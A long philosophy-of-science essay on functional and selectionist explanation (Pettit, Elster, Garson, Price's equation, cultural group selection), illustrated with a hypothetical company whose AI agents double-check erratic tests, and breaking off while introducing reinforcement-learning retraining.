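The functional explanation of unequal rewards is harder to defend. Suppose unequal rewards fill the important jobs, as Davis and Moore thought, and people begin to abandon such rewards. Everyone may see that important jobs are going unfilled, but nobody can restore the system of rewards alone, and each person would rather leave the effort to others. Only a central body such as a government could restore it, and Pettit leaves open whether one would. If it wouldn't, the functional account fails to explain even the resilience of unequal rewards. Resilience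 requires someone or something to respond when the benefit disappears, and the fact that everyone benefits doesn't guarantee such a response.

Another of Pettit's examples shows that nobody has to think about the benefit. He supposes that harsh criminal penalties persist because they placate the public. A reforming government shortens the sentences for some kind of crime, and the overall crime rate may even fall. Eventually someone commits an outrageous crime of that kind, the media report it, and the public is furious. Politicians who want to be reelected have a few seconds of television in which to respond, and the only effective response is to promise to be tougher, so the penalties go back up. The public is simply angry, though the politicians may be calculating. The example also shows that a loop can restore a policy that is harmful on the whole.

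### What a benefit on standby explains

Pettit accepts that a feedback loop which would operate only if needed explains neither how a pattern began nor why it continues. In his example, golf clubs exist because people enjoy golf, and the business contacts explain only why the clubs would survive higher fees.

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell, in *Function, Fitness and Disposition*, makes the corresponding objection in biology. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter had proposed that functions are dispositions, which depend on what a trait would do for its bearer, not on its history. Pettit cites their work when he introduces virtual selection. Mitchell argues that such "forward looking" accounts fail to address the explanatory problem that philosophers developed historical accounts to solve.

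The sociologists Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, also keep the historical requirement. They hold that an effect can explain why something is there only if that thing is kept or copied through a process of selection or reinforcement. They recognize a separate kind of argument that gives up historical accuracy for a clear mechanism and explains why a certain *type* of pattern would have emerged under varying historical circumstances.

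One of their examples is the philosopher David Lewis's account of conventions, such as driving on the right, as solutions to coordination problems. Pettit uses the same account as an example of resilience. Drivers keep to the right out of habit, but if the habit stopped serving them they would reconsider it. So they and Pettit disagree somewhat about what Lewis explains. Neither reading explains how any particular country came to drive on the right.

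Whether a loop has operated or only been on standby depends partly on how often something disturbs the pattern. Pettit mentions R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have equal numbers of males and females. If one sex becomes rarer, parents who produce more of it gain a reproductive advantage, which restores the balance. Chance alone keeps shifting the ratio slightly, so this loop has presumably run many times.

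The same is true of an example that Pettit takes from American history. He thinks economic interest can explain why slaveholding was so resilient before the Civil War, although slaveholders justified it by a more or less religious ideology. Opponents of slavery caused only temporary crises, but these were real disturbances. If the slaveholders' economic interests helped to end them, the loop operated, and the benefit helps to explain why slavery lasted as long as it did. Pettit himself remarks that a benefit that would protect a pattern has often protected it already. So a historian who finds that a pattern is resilient has reason to look for past threats and ask what defeated them.

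If nothing has threatened a practice in the past, its benefit explains only what would happen if something did. For example, a company that stood ready to order any missing double-check would make the habit of double-checking hard to get rid of, even if the agents had it only because of erratic tests.

### Removing the pattern

If resilience depends on what would happen after a disturbance, engineers can test for it by removing the pattern and seeing whether its benefit brings it back. Economists have run similar tests on pricing programs by forcing one program to cut its price and watching what followed. In the software teams, engineers could tell every second agent to stop rerunning tests, then withdraw the instruction a month later. They should also delete any mention of rerunning from the agents' notes, or an agent might resume the habit just because it finds a record of it.

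The habit's return doesn't by itself show that the benefit was responsible, because agents may start rerunning erratic tests the next morning, before any customer has found a fault. So the engineers have to vary the benefit separately from the habit. Suppose all ten teams have been double-checking. In five randomly chosen teams, a hidden program catches the faults that a second run would have caught, so complaints stay as low as before. In the other five, the faults reach customers. If the habit returns equally often in both groups, the loss of the benefit didn't bring it back. If it returns only where complaints rise, the loss probably brought it back.

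Ten teams can be enough for a clear result. There are 252 ways to choose five teams out of ten, so if the hidden program made no difference, the chance that all five returns fell in the group with complaints would be one in 252. Four returns against one is much weaker evidence, because a split at least that lopsided in the expected direction would happen by chance about one time in ten. The company can settle the matter by running more teams, which a historian of capitalism can't do.

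In a second experiment, the engineers can use the same hidden program to test why the habit continues from day to day. They leave the agents alone and let the program catch every fault that a second run would catch, so double-checking no longer reduces the faults that reach customers. If the habit fades, the benefit had been sustaining it. If it lasts much longer than the loop would take to respond, something else is keeping it going, although the benefit might still restore it after a disturbance.

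A loop on standby can be hard to see when another cause acts faster. Perhaps a manager would order the double-check back after a bad quarter, but the agents always resume it within a day because the tests are erratic. The engineers could then leave their instruction in force and see whether a manager cancels it once complaints rise. If the manager does so knowing that the double-check prevents faults, Cohen would call it a purposive elaboration and Elster an intentional explanation, and the experiment can't show which of them is right. The engineers also have to wait long enough, since a manager who reviews complaints once a quarter won't have responded after two weeks.

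Once removed, a habit may fail to return even though its benefit had been sustaining it. Suppose the company regularly replaces the team that draws the most complaints with a copy of the team that draws the fewest, and that double-checking has survived for a year because of this. If the engineers remove the habit from all ten teams at once, the company has no double-checking team left to copy. Golf clubs don't have this problem as long as former members remember them and can found a new one. To test whether copying sustains the double-check, engineers should remove it from some teams, leave it in the others, and wait for several rounds of replacement.

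## Which loops give a pattern a function

A feedback loop can preserve something that has no function. So even if the engineers' experiments show that a loop keeps the double-check going, it doesn't follow that the double-check has the function of catching faults.

### The leaking hose

The philosopher Larry Wright held that the function of X is Z if "X is there because it does Z" and Z is a result of X's being there (quoted in Godfrey-Smith, *Functions*, 1993). Earlier definitions ran to six lines or more, but Wright's two-line definition is enough to separate functions from lucky benefits.

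The village festival fits Wright's formula, as does any other pattern with an Elster-style feedback loop, but so do many things with no function. In 1976 Christopher Boorse gave counterexamples that Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, considers devastating. In one, a laboratory hose springs a leak and gives off a gas that knocks out every scientist who comes to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks out the scientists, and knocking them out is a result of the leak, so by the formula that is the leak's function. Mark Bedau's example is a stick that floats down a stream and brushes against a rock, where it creates a backwash that pins it in place. The backwash persists because the stick stays there.

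Even the noise of the heart can meet the demand for feedback. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, describes a doctor who hears something wrong in a patient's heartbeat and saves the patient's life, so that heart is now there partly because of the sound it makes.

The formula could be repaired by requiring that the effect benefit something, as Peter McLaughlin does, since nothing benefits a hose. Elster's definition has a similar condition. Garson objects that McLaughlin never explains what it is for a system to have a good, and suspects that no value-free explanation is possible. This objection matters less for villages and companies, whose members plainly have interests, but the repair fails even there. Suppose the scientists are exhausted, and a few hours of unconsciousness does them good. The leak then benefits a group, nobody intends or recognizes the benefit, and the loop passes through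 the group that benefits. But the leak would last just as long if the unconsciousness harmed them, so the formula must require that the benefit itself affect whether the thing lasts.

### What selection adds

In the early 1980s, Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan independently proposed another repair, which ties functions to selection. Selection is a process that keeps or copies some variants and eliminates others because of what they do. On this selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect that led selection to favor it over the alternatives. The theory correctly denies that the leak in the hose has a function, because no rival leaks disappeared for failing to knock anybody out.

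Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, recommends the theory for three reasons. It distinguishes a function from an accident. Some biologists think zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Stripes also entertain tourists on safari, but zebras didn't evolve them for that reason. The theory also explains why zebras are striped rather than plain. Finally, it allows for malfunction, because a trait's function depends on its history and not on what it can do today, so a broken arm still has the functions of an arm.

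Suppose an update makes the software teams' test program return saved results instead of running the tests again. The second agent still asks for a rerun, but the rerun can no longer catch faults. If selection kept the habit because it caught faults, the double-check has malfunctioned. If the habit came only from erratic tests, it never had a function, so it can't malfunction.

Godfrey-Smith uses fruit flies to show that a trait can have a helpful effect that is not its function. Heat speeds up the development of many invertebrates and leaves the adults smaller. In dry air, large fruit flies do better because they lose moisture less easily. In part of the Middle East the cool places are also the dry ones, so the flies grow large where it helps them. In Puerto Rico the dry places are warmer, so the flies grow small where they need to be large. Godfrey-Smith concludes that this metabolism does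 not have the function of adjusting the flies' size, even where it helps, since any fly built this way would respond to heat in the same way. By the same reasoning, if an agent reruns erratic tests because it reruns anything inconsistent, dealing with erratic tests is not the function of that habit, even where it helps.

Selection, like the benefits of the village festival, may explain why a thing has lasted without explaining how it began. Robert Cummins thinks functions don't explain why things are there, and he mentions a huge stone that holds holy water in a bowl-shaped hollow made by a glacier. McClamrock (1993) replies in *Functional Analysis and Etiology* that the stone's ability to hold water explains its place in the ritual, but not its shape.

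### Keeping without copying

Millikan ascribes functions only to things that belong to a line of copies, such as a heart, which descends from earlier hearts. Godfrey-Smith accepts this restriction but points out that it is difficult to apply to learning, because it is hard to see a state of an animal's brain as a copy of earlier states that did the same job.

Garson drops the requirement of copying. In his view, a trait can also get a function by outlasting its rivals because of something it does. His main example is competition between synapses, the connections through which nerve cells communicate. In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel covered one eye of newborn kittens. Within a few months most cells in the visual cortex responded only to the open eye, and this didn't change when the cover came off. Disuse alone can't be the reason, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes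 kept cells that could respond to either eye. The connections from the open eye must have driven out the others. Synapses don't reproduce, but the survivors are there because they carried visual information and their rivals didn't.

Trial-and-error learning is similar. An animal runs, jumps and pulls a lever, and only the lever produces food, so it comes to pull the lever more than it runs or jumps. Millikan treats each pull as a copy of the one before. Garson thinks it may be more accurate to say that the animal has kept one disposition in preference to others. Either way, the food explains the behavior, and he argues that anyone who accepts the selected-effects theory for its three advantages should accept these cases too. (A philosopher who accepts the theory for some other reason, such as how evolutionary biologists use the word, needn't agree.)

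When one nerve cell often activates another, the connection between them may grow stronger without weakening other connections, a process known as Hebb's rule. Garson says that strengthening without competition between connections creates no new function and at most amplifies an existing one.

This complicates Elster's kind of example. If the villagers once tried a market and a procession, and settled on the festival because it left them on better terms, the festival has a function. If they have only ever held festivals, and each one makes the next more likely, the case looks like Hebb's rule. A summer without a festival is also an alternative, but the villagers never tried one, so its results could not have affected whether they kept the festival. Durkheim's account of punishment has the same gap. Punishing crimes may preserve the feelings that lead people to punish them, but Durkheim's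 loop includes no rival practice that lost out.

### Rocks on a beach

Without the requirement of copying, too many things seem to count as functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks hardness is a function of rocks. Tim Lewens calls this kind of process sorting. He argues that the reasons for thinking natural selection creates functions also apply to sorting, and concludes that looking for a principled line between genuine and merely apparent functions is a waste of time.

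Garson argues that selection requires a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. He considers the rocks only a collection, because how long one lasts has nothing to do with how long another does. Neander objected that rocks in a pile do interact, because hard ones grind down soft ones. Garson answers with a measure borrowed from John Matthewson, which divides the number of pairs that affect each other by the number of possible pairs. In a flat pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of 45 possible pairs touch, a score of 0.4. When several nerve cells compete for one muscle fiber, the success of one means the failure of all the others, and the score is close to 1.

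Garson admits that any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, and suggests that being a population may be a matter of degree. A referee also objected that the score for one region of the brain is only about 0.08, much lower than for the rocks. Garson replies that the relevant population is not the whole region but the synapses competing for the same target. So the score depends on what an investigator counts as the population, and choosing that requires some prior idea of which things compete with each other.

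Cohen's ten communities without a religion count as sorting, at least if they had no dealings with one another. So would the software teams if the company shut down any team with more than 20 complaints a month without replacing it. After a year most of the remaining teams might double-check, but no team would have lost its place to another. If the company instead shut down whichever team had the most complaints, every team's record would affect every other's chances, and the score would be 45 out of 45. It is a little odd that a function should depend on whether the company compares teams with one another, since faults decide which teams last in both cases.

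Copying makes a clearer difference, because when a copy of a double-checking team takes over the seventh team's work, the low fault count seems to explain why the agents doing that work now double-check, and not just why some teams are left. Elliott Sober has denied that selection can explain an individual's traits even when there is copying. He argues that if selection had gone the other way, this individual would have had the same trait or never existed. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, replies that this test is too strict. Leaves on the line in London and a strike in Paris can both help explain why a traveler failed to reach Paris, even if removing either one alone would not have got the traveler there. Birch prefers to ask what would have been different if the alternative had come about in the most plausible way. The seventh team would most plausibly lack the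 double-checking habit because a team without it drew the fewest complaints and the company copied that team, so the low fault count belongs in the explanation.

### Systems that maintain themselves

Some philosophers think rivals are unnecessary. The best-known are Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*. In Garson's summary, they start from systems whose parts depend on one another and together keep the whole going. A heart pumps blood, which feeds the body's cells, including the heart's own. The heart therefore helps to keep itself in existence, and on their account that is enough to give it a function, whatever its ancestors did. Because candle flames and hurricanes also maintain themselves, they also require that the parts make different contributions to the whole.

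This would be a convenient theory for social groups, since many have no obvious rivals. A single team of agents that has run for a year could have functions of its own if each agent's work kept the others working.

Garson's counterexample is panic disorder. A person who has had a panic attack watches for odd bodily sensations, and so notices more that can be mistaken for a heart attack. The person also avoids whatever set off the first attack, so never learns that it was harmless. Vigilance, false belief and the attacks make different contributions, and together they keep the disorder going. But psychologists describe panic disorder as a dysfunction, and don't think attacks have the function of making people vigilant.

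Mossio and colleagues could reply that only contributions to the whole person count. Garson thinks they would then lose the generality they wanted, because they have also suggested that parts of ecosystems have functions. A harder objection is that a thing can have functions of its own while harming its host, and Garson agrees that parts of tumors do. But cancer cells vary and compete, so when a treatment blocks one way of growing, cells with another way can take over. Nothing comparable is known to happen in panic disorder.

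The argument relies on how clinicians talk, and they could be wrong about panic. The contrast with tumors is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on the word "function". A loop without rivals can explain why a pattern hasn't stopped. Selection can also explain why this pattern exists instead of another, and if an engineer blocks the pattern, another with the same effect may replace it. It therefore seems better to reserve "function" for the effects that selection favored, while allowing that a self-maintaining loop is still a feedback loop and can explain why a pattern persists.

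Garson, in *How to be a function pluralist*, accepts that biologists sometimes use "function" more loosely, to mean a part's contribution to the whole, without any claim about history. The second agent has a function in this sense as soon as it catches a fault, but this explains how the team works, not why the double-check is there.

### What decided it, and against what

Selection usually keeps several effects together, but only some of them matter to the outcome. Sober gives the example of a toy with balls of different sizes and trays with smaller and smaller holes. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* being small. Similarly, if the company copies the team with the fewest complaints, and that team also writes unusually long notes, long notes will spread without having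 a function.

*Does teleology hang on in Venice*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, is skeptical of this distinction. It accepts that we can say a trait spread by selection, but holds that anything further is about us and how we describe things. That seems wrong for the balls, because someone could paint a large ball green and see whether it reaches the bottom. The skeptic has a better case when two effects always occur together.

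The double-check catches faults, so fewer reach customers, and fewer customers complain as a result. The managers see only the complaints. To find out which of these effects the company selects for, the engineers need a team that has some of them without the others, for example one that releases as many faults as ever but makes it hard to complain. If the company would copy that team too, it is selecting for few complaints, and catching faults matters only as a means of reducing them.

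A different problem is that another pattern might have served the same function. Carl Hempel, who thought that an explanation should let us infer the thing explained, raised this objection to functional explanation in 1959. Blood has to circulate, but we can infer only that something circulates it, not that there are hearts, since another kind of pump could do the same. The Hopi could presumably have brought their scattered members together with a feast instead of a rain ceremony.

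Wright's answer, as Godfrey-Smith presents it, is that an explanation only has to exclude the alternatives we are asking about, or make them less likely. Selection makes these alternatives definite, because they are the rivals that actually existed. If the teams that disappeared had no second check, the fault count explains why the remaining teams have one. But if no team ever tried, say, releasing each repair to a few customers first, the fault count doesn't explain why the remaining teams rerun tests instead.

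Now suppose that three of the ten teams do release repairs gradually, that the other seven double-check, and that both methods work equally well. With repeated replacement, all the teams will eventually descend from the same one of the original ten. Each of the ten is equally likely to be that ancestor, so the double-check has a 70% chance of taking over. If it does, preventing faults explains why every team has some safeguard, but luck explains why that safeguard is the double-check.

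### A moving target

Elster's remaining doubt about social selection, which led him to reject the comparison with biology, is that societies change too quickly. Prices, laws and technologies may change before the firms and customs badly adapted to them have disappeared, so we shouldn't assume that the survivors at any given moment suit their circumstances.

The arithmetic supports him when selection is weak. Suppose the company has thousands of teams, and each round of replacement increases the ratio of teams with the habit to teams without it by 10%. To go from 1% of teams to 99%, that ratio has to grow 9,801-fold, which takes 97 rounds, or about 24 years at one round a quarter. If the ratio doubles each round, it takes 14 rounds, or three and a half years. Test programs could easily change more often than that.

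But a change matters only if it affects whether the pattern still helps. The company may get new customers every week, yet a second run will keep catching faults as long as the tests stay erratic. Elster's objection also applies only to a particular loop, since a learner that adjusts its behavior every day can follow a target that quarterly replacement would miss.

A feedback loop may start to favor a pattern for a new reason. According to McClamrock, early wings probably spread because they regulated temperature, and only later because they helped animals move. Godfrey-Smith therefore ties a trait's function to the effects that have recently maintained it. On this view, the paternity rule that Durkheim traced from Rome to modern France could have had one function under Roman law and another in his own time, but only if something in each period would have removed the rule had it been useless.

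### Three questions to put to a loop

Anyone who finds a feedback loop in a group of agents should ask three questions before calling an effect of the pattern its function:

1. *Were there rival patterns that lost out?* The company needs records of the teams it shut down, which are the records it is most likely to have deleted.
2. *Which effect decided it?* It helps to know what figures the managers looked at, but the better evidence is a case where two effects came apart.
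3. *Does the loop act faster than circumstances change?* Here the dates matter: when each replacement happened, and when anything changed that affected whether the pattern was worth having.

Suppose the records show that the company replaced six teams over eighteen months, none of which double-checked, and that each replacement was a copy of a team that did. A team that hid its complaint form lasted no longer than the others, because the managers also counted the faults they found themselves. The tests were as erratic at the end as at the beginning. That would be good evidence that the double-check has the function of reducing faults, but it wouldn't settle whether the loop had acted on the teams or on the agents in them.

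## Whether the loop acts on the group or on its members

Suppose the company stops replacing whole teams and instead scores each agent by the number of faults the agent finds. Every month it replaces the lowest scorers, whichever team they work in, with copies of the highest scorers. Double-checkers find more faults, so the habit of double-checking spreads. Teams full of double-checkers also release fewer faults, which is good for the team's record and for the company. But the habit would spread just as fast if nobody fixed the faults the agents found, so the teams' better records don't explain why it spreads.

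The three earlier questions have good answers here. Rival habits lost out because they were worse at finding faults, and nothing important changed in the meantime. The fourth question is whether the loop acts on the group or on its members. If it acts only on the members, the pattern may have a function for each of them, but its benefit to the group is a by-product.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* retells a simple case, Hayek's account of how a path forms in the woods. Each walker takes the easiest route and so makes it slightly easier for the next walker. The loop runs entirely through the convenience of individual walkers. If the path also happens to stop fires from spreading to the village, that benefit does not help keep it open.

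A pattern can also last because it suits each member, even if nobody wants the pattern as a whole. Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, describes a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which 35 white and 35 black people live in a row of 70 houses, in random order. Each person wants only to avoid being in the minority among nine houses, their own and the four on either side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets this condition. After two rounds of moving, everyone is satisfied and the street consists of six segregated clusters. The clusters last whether they are good or bad for the town.

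The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work Curren discusses, contrasts explanations like Schelling's with those in which selection among societies preserves the institutions that help a society succeed. Curren argues that in social life the second kind would only be a special case of the first. That seems right in one way, since a society succeeds or fails only through what people do. But it still matters whether a person's fate depends on their own conduct or on their group's.

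### Price's equation

A loop can act on groups and on members at the same time, and in opposite directions. Suppose the company now sets each team's size by its complaint record, so a team with few complaints gets more agents next quarter. Within a team, it fills the places with copies of the agents that finished the most repairs. Double-checking takes time, so an agent that does it finishes fewer repairs than its teammates. Take two teams of ten, and call the agents that double-check "checkers":

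| | Team A | Team B | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers before | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Copies per checker | 1.5 | 0.5 | |
| Copies per non-checker | 1.8 | 0.8 | |
| Checkers after | 12 of 15.6 (76.9%) | 1 of 7.4 (13.5%) | 13 of 23 (56.5%) |

The fractions are averages over many teams of each kind. The share of checkers falls within both teams but rises overall, because the team with more checkers grew while the other shrank.

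The population geneticist George Price devised an equation that separates the two effects. Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, credits Price himself with the version that divides selection into a part between groups and a part within them:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(W_k, Z_k)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(W_k \, \Delta Z_k)}{\bar{w}}$$

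The symbols have these meanings:

- $\bar{z}$ is the share of checkers among all agents, and $\Delta$ means the change from one round to the next.
- $k$ stands for a team, here A or B.
- $Z_k$ is the share of checkers in team $k$.
- $W_k$ is the average number of copies per agent in team $k$.
- $\bar{w}$ is the average number of copies per agent in both teams together.
- $\operatorname{E}$ is the average over teams, which counts each team in proportion to its size at the start.
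- $\operatorname{Cov}$ is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. To find it, multiply each team's distance from the average on one quantity by its distance on the other, then average the results.

Team A leaves 1.56 copies per agent and team B leaves 0.74, so the average is 1.15. Team A is 0.41 above that average, and its share of checkers is 0.30 above the average share. Team B is below by the same amounts. The product of the two deviations is 0.123 for each team, so the covariance is 0.123, and dividing it by 1.15 gives a between-team term of +0.107.

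The second term weights the change within each team by that team's copies per agent. This is 1.56 × −0.031 in team A and 0.74 × −0.065 in team B. Both come to −0.048, and dividing by 1.15 gives a within-team term of −0.042. The two terms add up to 0.065, the rise from 50% to 56.5%.

The equation always gives the correct change in the overall share because it is an algebraic identity. The new overall share is the average of $W_k$ times each team's new share, divided by $\bar{w}$. Each team's new share is its old share plus its change, and the change gives the second term. That leaves the average of $W_k$ times the old share, also divided by $\bar{w}$. The average of a product equals the covariance plus the product of the two averages. The covariance, divided by $\bar{w}$, gives the first term. The product of the averages, divided by $\bar{w}$, is the old overall share, which we subtract to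 find the change.

If the copying rates in this example stayed the same, the checkers' share would peak at about 63% after three rounds and drop below half by the eighth. By then team B has almost disappeared, so the company has little difference between teams to act on, while the checkers' share of team A is still falling. Selection between groups needs something that keeps the groups different. When the company copies a whole team at once, as in the earlier example, the copy has the same share of checkers as the original, so the within-team term is zero.

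### A team effect that isn't there

If the company instead ignored teams, and every checker in the same two teams left 1.5 copies and every non-checker left 0.8, the checkers' share would rise from 50% to 65.2%. Price's between-team term would be +0.055, more than a third of the total change, although no agent's prospects depended on its team. Team A would grow faster only because it had more checkers. If one team consisted entirely of checkers and the other had none, the between-team term would account for the whole change.

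Bourrat (2016) argues that the Price equation generally can't detect by-products of this kind, in which selection at one level creates a difference at another. Okasha and Otsuka explain in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that this is because the equation is a statistical identity, so its terms describe causes only if we add causal assumptions.

The usual remedy is contextual analysis, a regression that predicts an agent's number of copies from its own habit and the share of checkers in its team. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*, it has become the most widely used method in experimental and field studies of selection at several levels. When the company ignores teams, being a checker adds 0.7 copies and the team's share of checkers adds nothing. In the earlier example, being a checker reduces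 an agent's copies by 0.3, while working in team A rather than team B adds one copy, or about 0.17 for each additional checker in the team if each one helps equally.

The engineers can test this by moving a checker from team B to team A without changing its habits. If the company ignores teams, the checker leaves 1.5 copies on either team. If the company rewards teams, it goes from 0.5 copies to 1.5. Team A might have had easier software to repair, so it would be better still to pick teams at random and change how many checkers each one has.

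Contextual analysis has trouble when every group keeps a fixed size, which biologists call soft selection. Suppose each team always has ten agents, and within a team a checker is twice as likely as a non-checker to supply any given copy. A checker then leaves an average of 1.1 copies in a team with eight checkers but 1.7 in a team with two, because it competes with fewer checkers there. The regression gives a team effect, even though no team ever gains at another's expense. Price's between-team term is zero, which looks like the better answer. The philosopher Samir Okasha preferred Price's method for this case, but Bourrat replies that neither method separates the causes properly under soft selection. For the software company, it seems best to say that agents competed inside their teams and that the makeup of the team affected how hard the competition was.

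### Is the fourth question only about bookkeeping?

Some biologists would doubt that the question has a real answer. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, distinguishes two ways to describe the evolution of cooperation. One treats the group as part of each individual's surroundings and counts only individuals' success, while the other also assigns success to groups. Smith holds that they describe the same process from different perspectives, though researchers disagree about how far the mathematics matches in complicated cases.

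The software company could say either that teams with more checkers do better or that an agent does better when its teammates check. On both descriptions, an agent's fate depends on what its teammates do. When the company ignores teams, an agent's fate doesn't depend on its teammates, so the company works differently depending on whether it takes teams into account.

The two traditions use the word "altruism" differently. A checker in team B leaves fewer copies than its non-checking teammates. It would leave more copies if it stopped checking, because it would save 0.3 and lose only the 0.17 that its own checking adds. Smith calls this strong altruism, and it can spread only if checkers tend to end up in teams with other checkers. If each additional checker instead added 0.4 copies for everyone in the team, a checker would still leave fewer copies than its non-checking teammates, but more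 than if it stopped. This is weak altruism, which can spread even if the company assigns agents to teams at random. Many biologists wouldn't call it altruism, since the checker gains from its own checking.

With the original figures, a split of eight checkers in one team and two in the other is barely uneven enough for the overall share of checkers to rise. If the split were seven and three, and each additional checker still added 0.17 copies, that share would fall slightly, from 50% to 49.3%.

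### How fast groups replace one another

Anthropologists have asked whether human customs spread through selection between groups. According to the theory of cultural group selection, people within a group come to behave alike because they copy the majority, imitate prestigious people or punish anyone who breaks the rules. Groups then differ in their customs, and those with more cooperative customs outcompete the others. Smith notes that human groups would rarely stay genetically different enough for such selection, because so many people move between them. Differences in custom can survive migration if newcomers adopt the customs of the group they join.

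To show cultural group selection, *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* requires that groups differ in some custom and that the custom spreads from group to group at different rates. The custom can spread by imitation or because the groups that have it survive. Crews can copy a radio antenna they see on another boat. They can't see another group's bookkeeping, but a good system may still spread if the groups without one fail.

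In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used ethnographies from New Guinea to estimate how often groups fail. Turchin reports their results in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 18% of clans disappeared in a 25-year generation. Across the peoples they studied, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites the same study for a rate of 10%. Typically, a clan disappeared when it lost a war and most of its members scattered and joined clans where they had relatives.

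These rates are high for human groups, but they would spread a custom slowly. Suppose a custom halves a clan's risk of disappearing, from 20% to 10% in a generation, and the surviving clans divide to replace those lost. Then the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it grows by 12.5% a generation. The custom would need more than 37 generations, or over 900 years, to spread from a tenth of the clans to nine-tenths. Crops, weapons and neighbors can change in that time, so Elster's worry about a moving target applies.

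The loop also works at a particular scale. New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, so whole language groups must rarely have replaced one another. Turchin concludes that the fighting, though intense, took place between small groups and did little to favor customs that would unite large ones. A custom that helps one Enga clan defeat another may harm the Enga as a whole. The same could happen in the software company, where a team might get a better record by monopolizing the test machines. So an answer to the fourth question should name the group.

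*Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* models a faster route, in which people imitate others in neighboring groups and no group has to die out. In the model, customs that benefit a group can spread rapidly under plausible conditions, and good customs from different groups can combine. If people imitate their neighbors because the neighbors are better off, and the neighbors are better off because their whole group follows a custom, the group's benefit helps to explain the custom's spread.

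The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that human customs descend from one another in the way selection requires. As *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* summarizes the criticism, people usually learn from several members of their community and from their own experience, so a custom has no clear parent. This criticism matters less for a team of agents that the company copies whole, because the copy has one parent.

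Smith's main doubt is closer to the fourth question. People seem to judge, design and change their customs for their own advantage instead of accepting whatever their group does. Since a person often does well when the group does, this may produce customs that are good for the group, especially in wartime. Groups with good customs will still defeat groups without them, but those victories may play no part in explaining the customs. The most informative customs are therefore those that leave each follower worse off even after counting the follower's share of the group's gain. Few customs are likely to meet that condition without punishment, and punishment makes it in each person's interest to follow them.

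### Do groups have to want anything?

Elster had a more basic objection to explaining things by their benefits to groups. In his essay for Roemer's collection, he argues that functional explanation in Marx goes together with a philosophy of history inherited from Hegel. In that philosophy, "Capital" and "Humanity" are collective subjects that come before individuals in the order of explanation, and history moves toward its goal no matter what particular people do.

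Elster opposes this with methodological individualism, a doctrine the sociologist Max Weber had worked out early in the twentieth century. Weber didn't mind people saying that a firm has plans or suffers losses, but he thought sociologists must treat the firm as the result of what individuals do. He argued that only individuals act from motives, and that we understand an action by understanding its motive.

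The American economist Mancur Olson supplied a practical reason for the doctrine in his work on collective action, where he argued that a shared interest doesn't give each person an incentive to serve it. The same is true of the checkers. If each additional checker gives everyone 0.17 more copies, each agent in a team of ten checkers leaves 1.83 copies, compared with 0.47 in a team with none. Yet every agent leaves more copies if it doesn't check. Anyone who explains the checking by its benefit to the team has to say what overcomes this incentive not to check.

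In our example, the company selects among teams by giving more places to those with fewer complaints. Customers complain, a manager reads a table of figures, and a program deletes some agents and copies others. The teams don't want, notice or decide anything in this process. We explain the result in terms of teams because the manager's table lists teams, and whether an agent is deleted or copied depends on its team's row. Weber's reason for starting from individuals doesn't apply, since we don't attribute a motive to the team. A team could acquire a function this way without having any goal.

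Every step in this story is also an action by an individual person or program, so a methodological individualist can accept it. Only a stricter individualism, which doesn't allow groups in explanations at all, would rule it out. Schwartz (1993), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's objection depends on such a version, an implausible one that would do away with social phenomena altogether. Schwartz adds that Elster's own demand for mechanisms defends functional explanation better than Cohen's laws do. Levine, Sober and Wright, in *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, also reject methodological individualism as a rule for Marxists, though they agree that Marxists need no special method beyond good scientific practice.

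Elster's complaint still counts against many of the explanations he had in mind. Even Karl Popper's student J. W. N. Watkins, a strict individualist, allowed "half-way" explanations that connect two facts about a society, such as inflation and unemployment, without tracing them to individuals. But a half-way explanation works better for the loop in the software company than for labor-saving inventions. The company has ten teams, and the ones with the most complaints disappear. A country has only one capitalist class, so no rival class could have lost out by inventing the wrong machines. Capitalist classes in different countries might compete through trade or war, and a historian could look for one that lost its position because its firms failed to save labor. Without such a case, there is no evidence of a loop that acts on the capitalist class as a whole.

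## Retraining

So far the company has changed its teams only by copying some agents and deleting others. It could instead change the model that the agents run on. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how likely it is to write each possible next piece of text. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights according to how well the model's past behavior turned out. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for a chatbot, and it is much the same for agents:

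1. The model attempts a task, usually several times. The attempts differ because chance plays a part in what the model writes.
2. A program, a person or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward.
3. A training algorithm changes the weights slightly, so that the model becomes more likely to do what it did in the high-scoring attempts and less likely to do what it did in the low-scoring ones.
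4. The model attempts more tasks with its new weights.

Retraining could supply the feedback mechanism that the double-checking agents seemed to lack. When rerunning a test catches a fault, it can raise the score of the work. After the next round of training, the model reruns tests more often, even if no agent has any record of the fault.

### One step of learning

The basic rule for the third step is the policy gradient. For a model with a single weight, it is:

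$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \, r \, \frac{d}{d\theta} \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

- $\theta$ is the weight.
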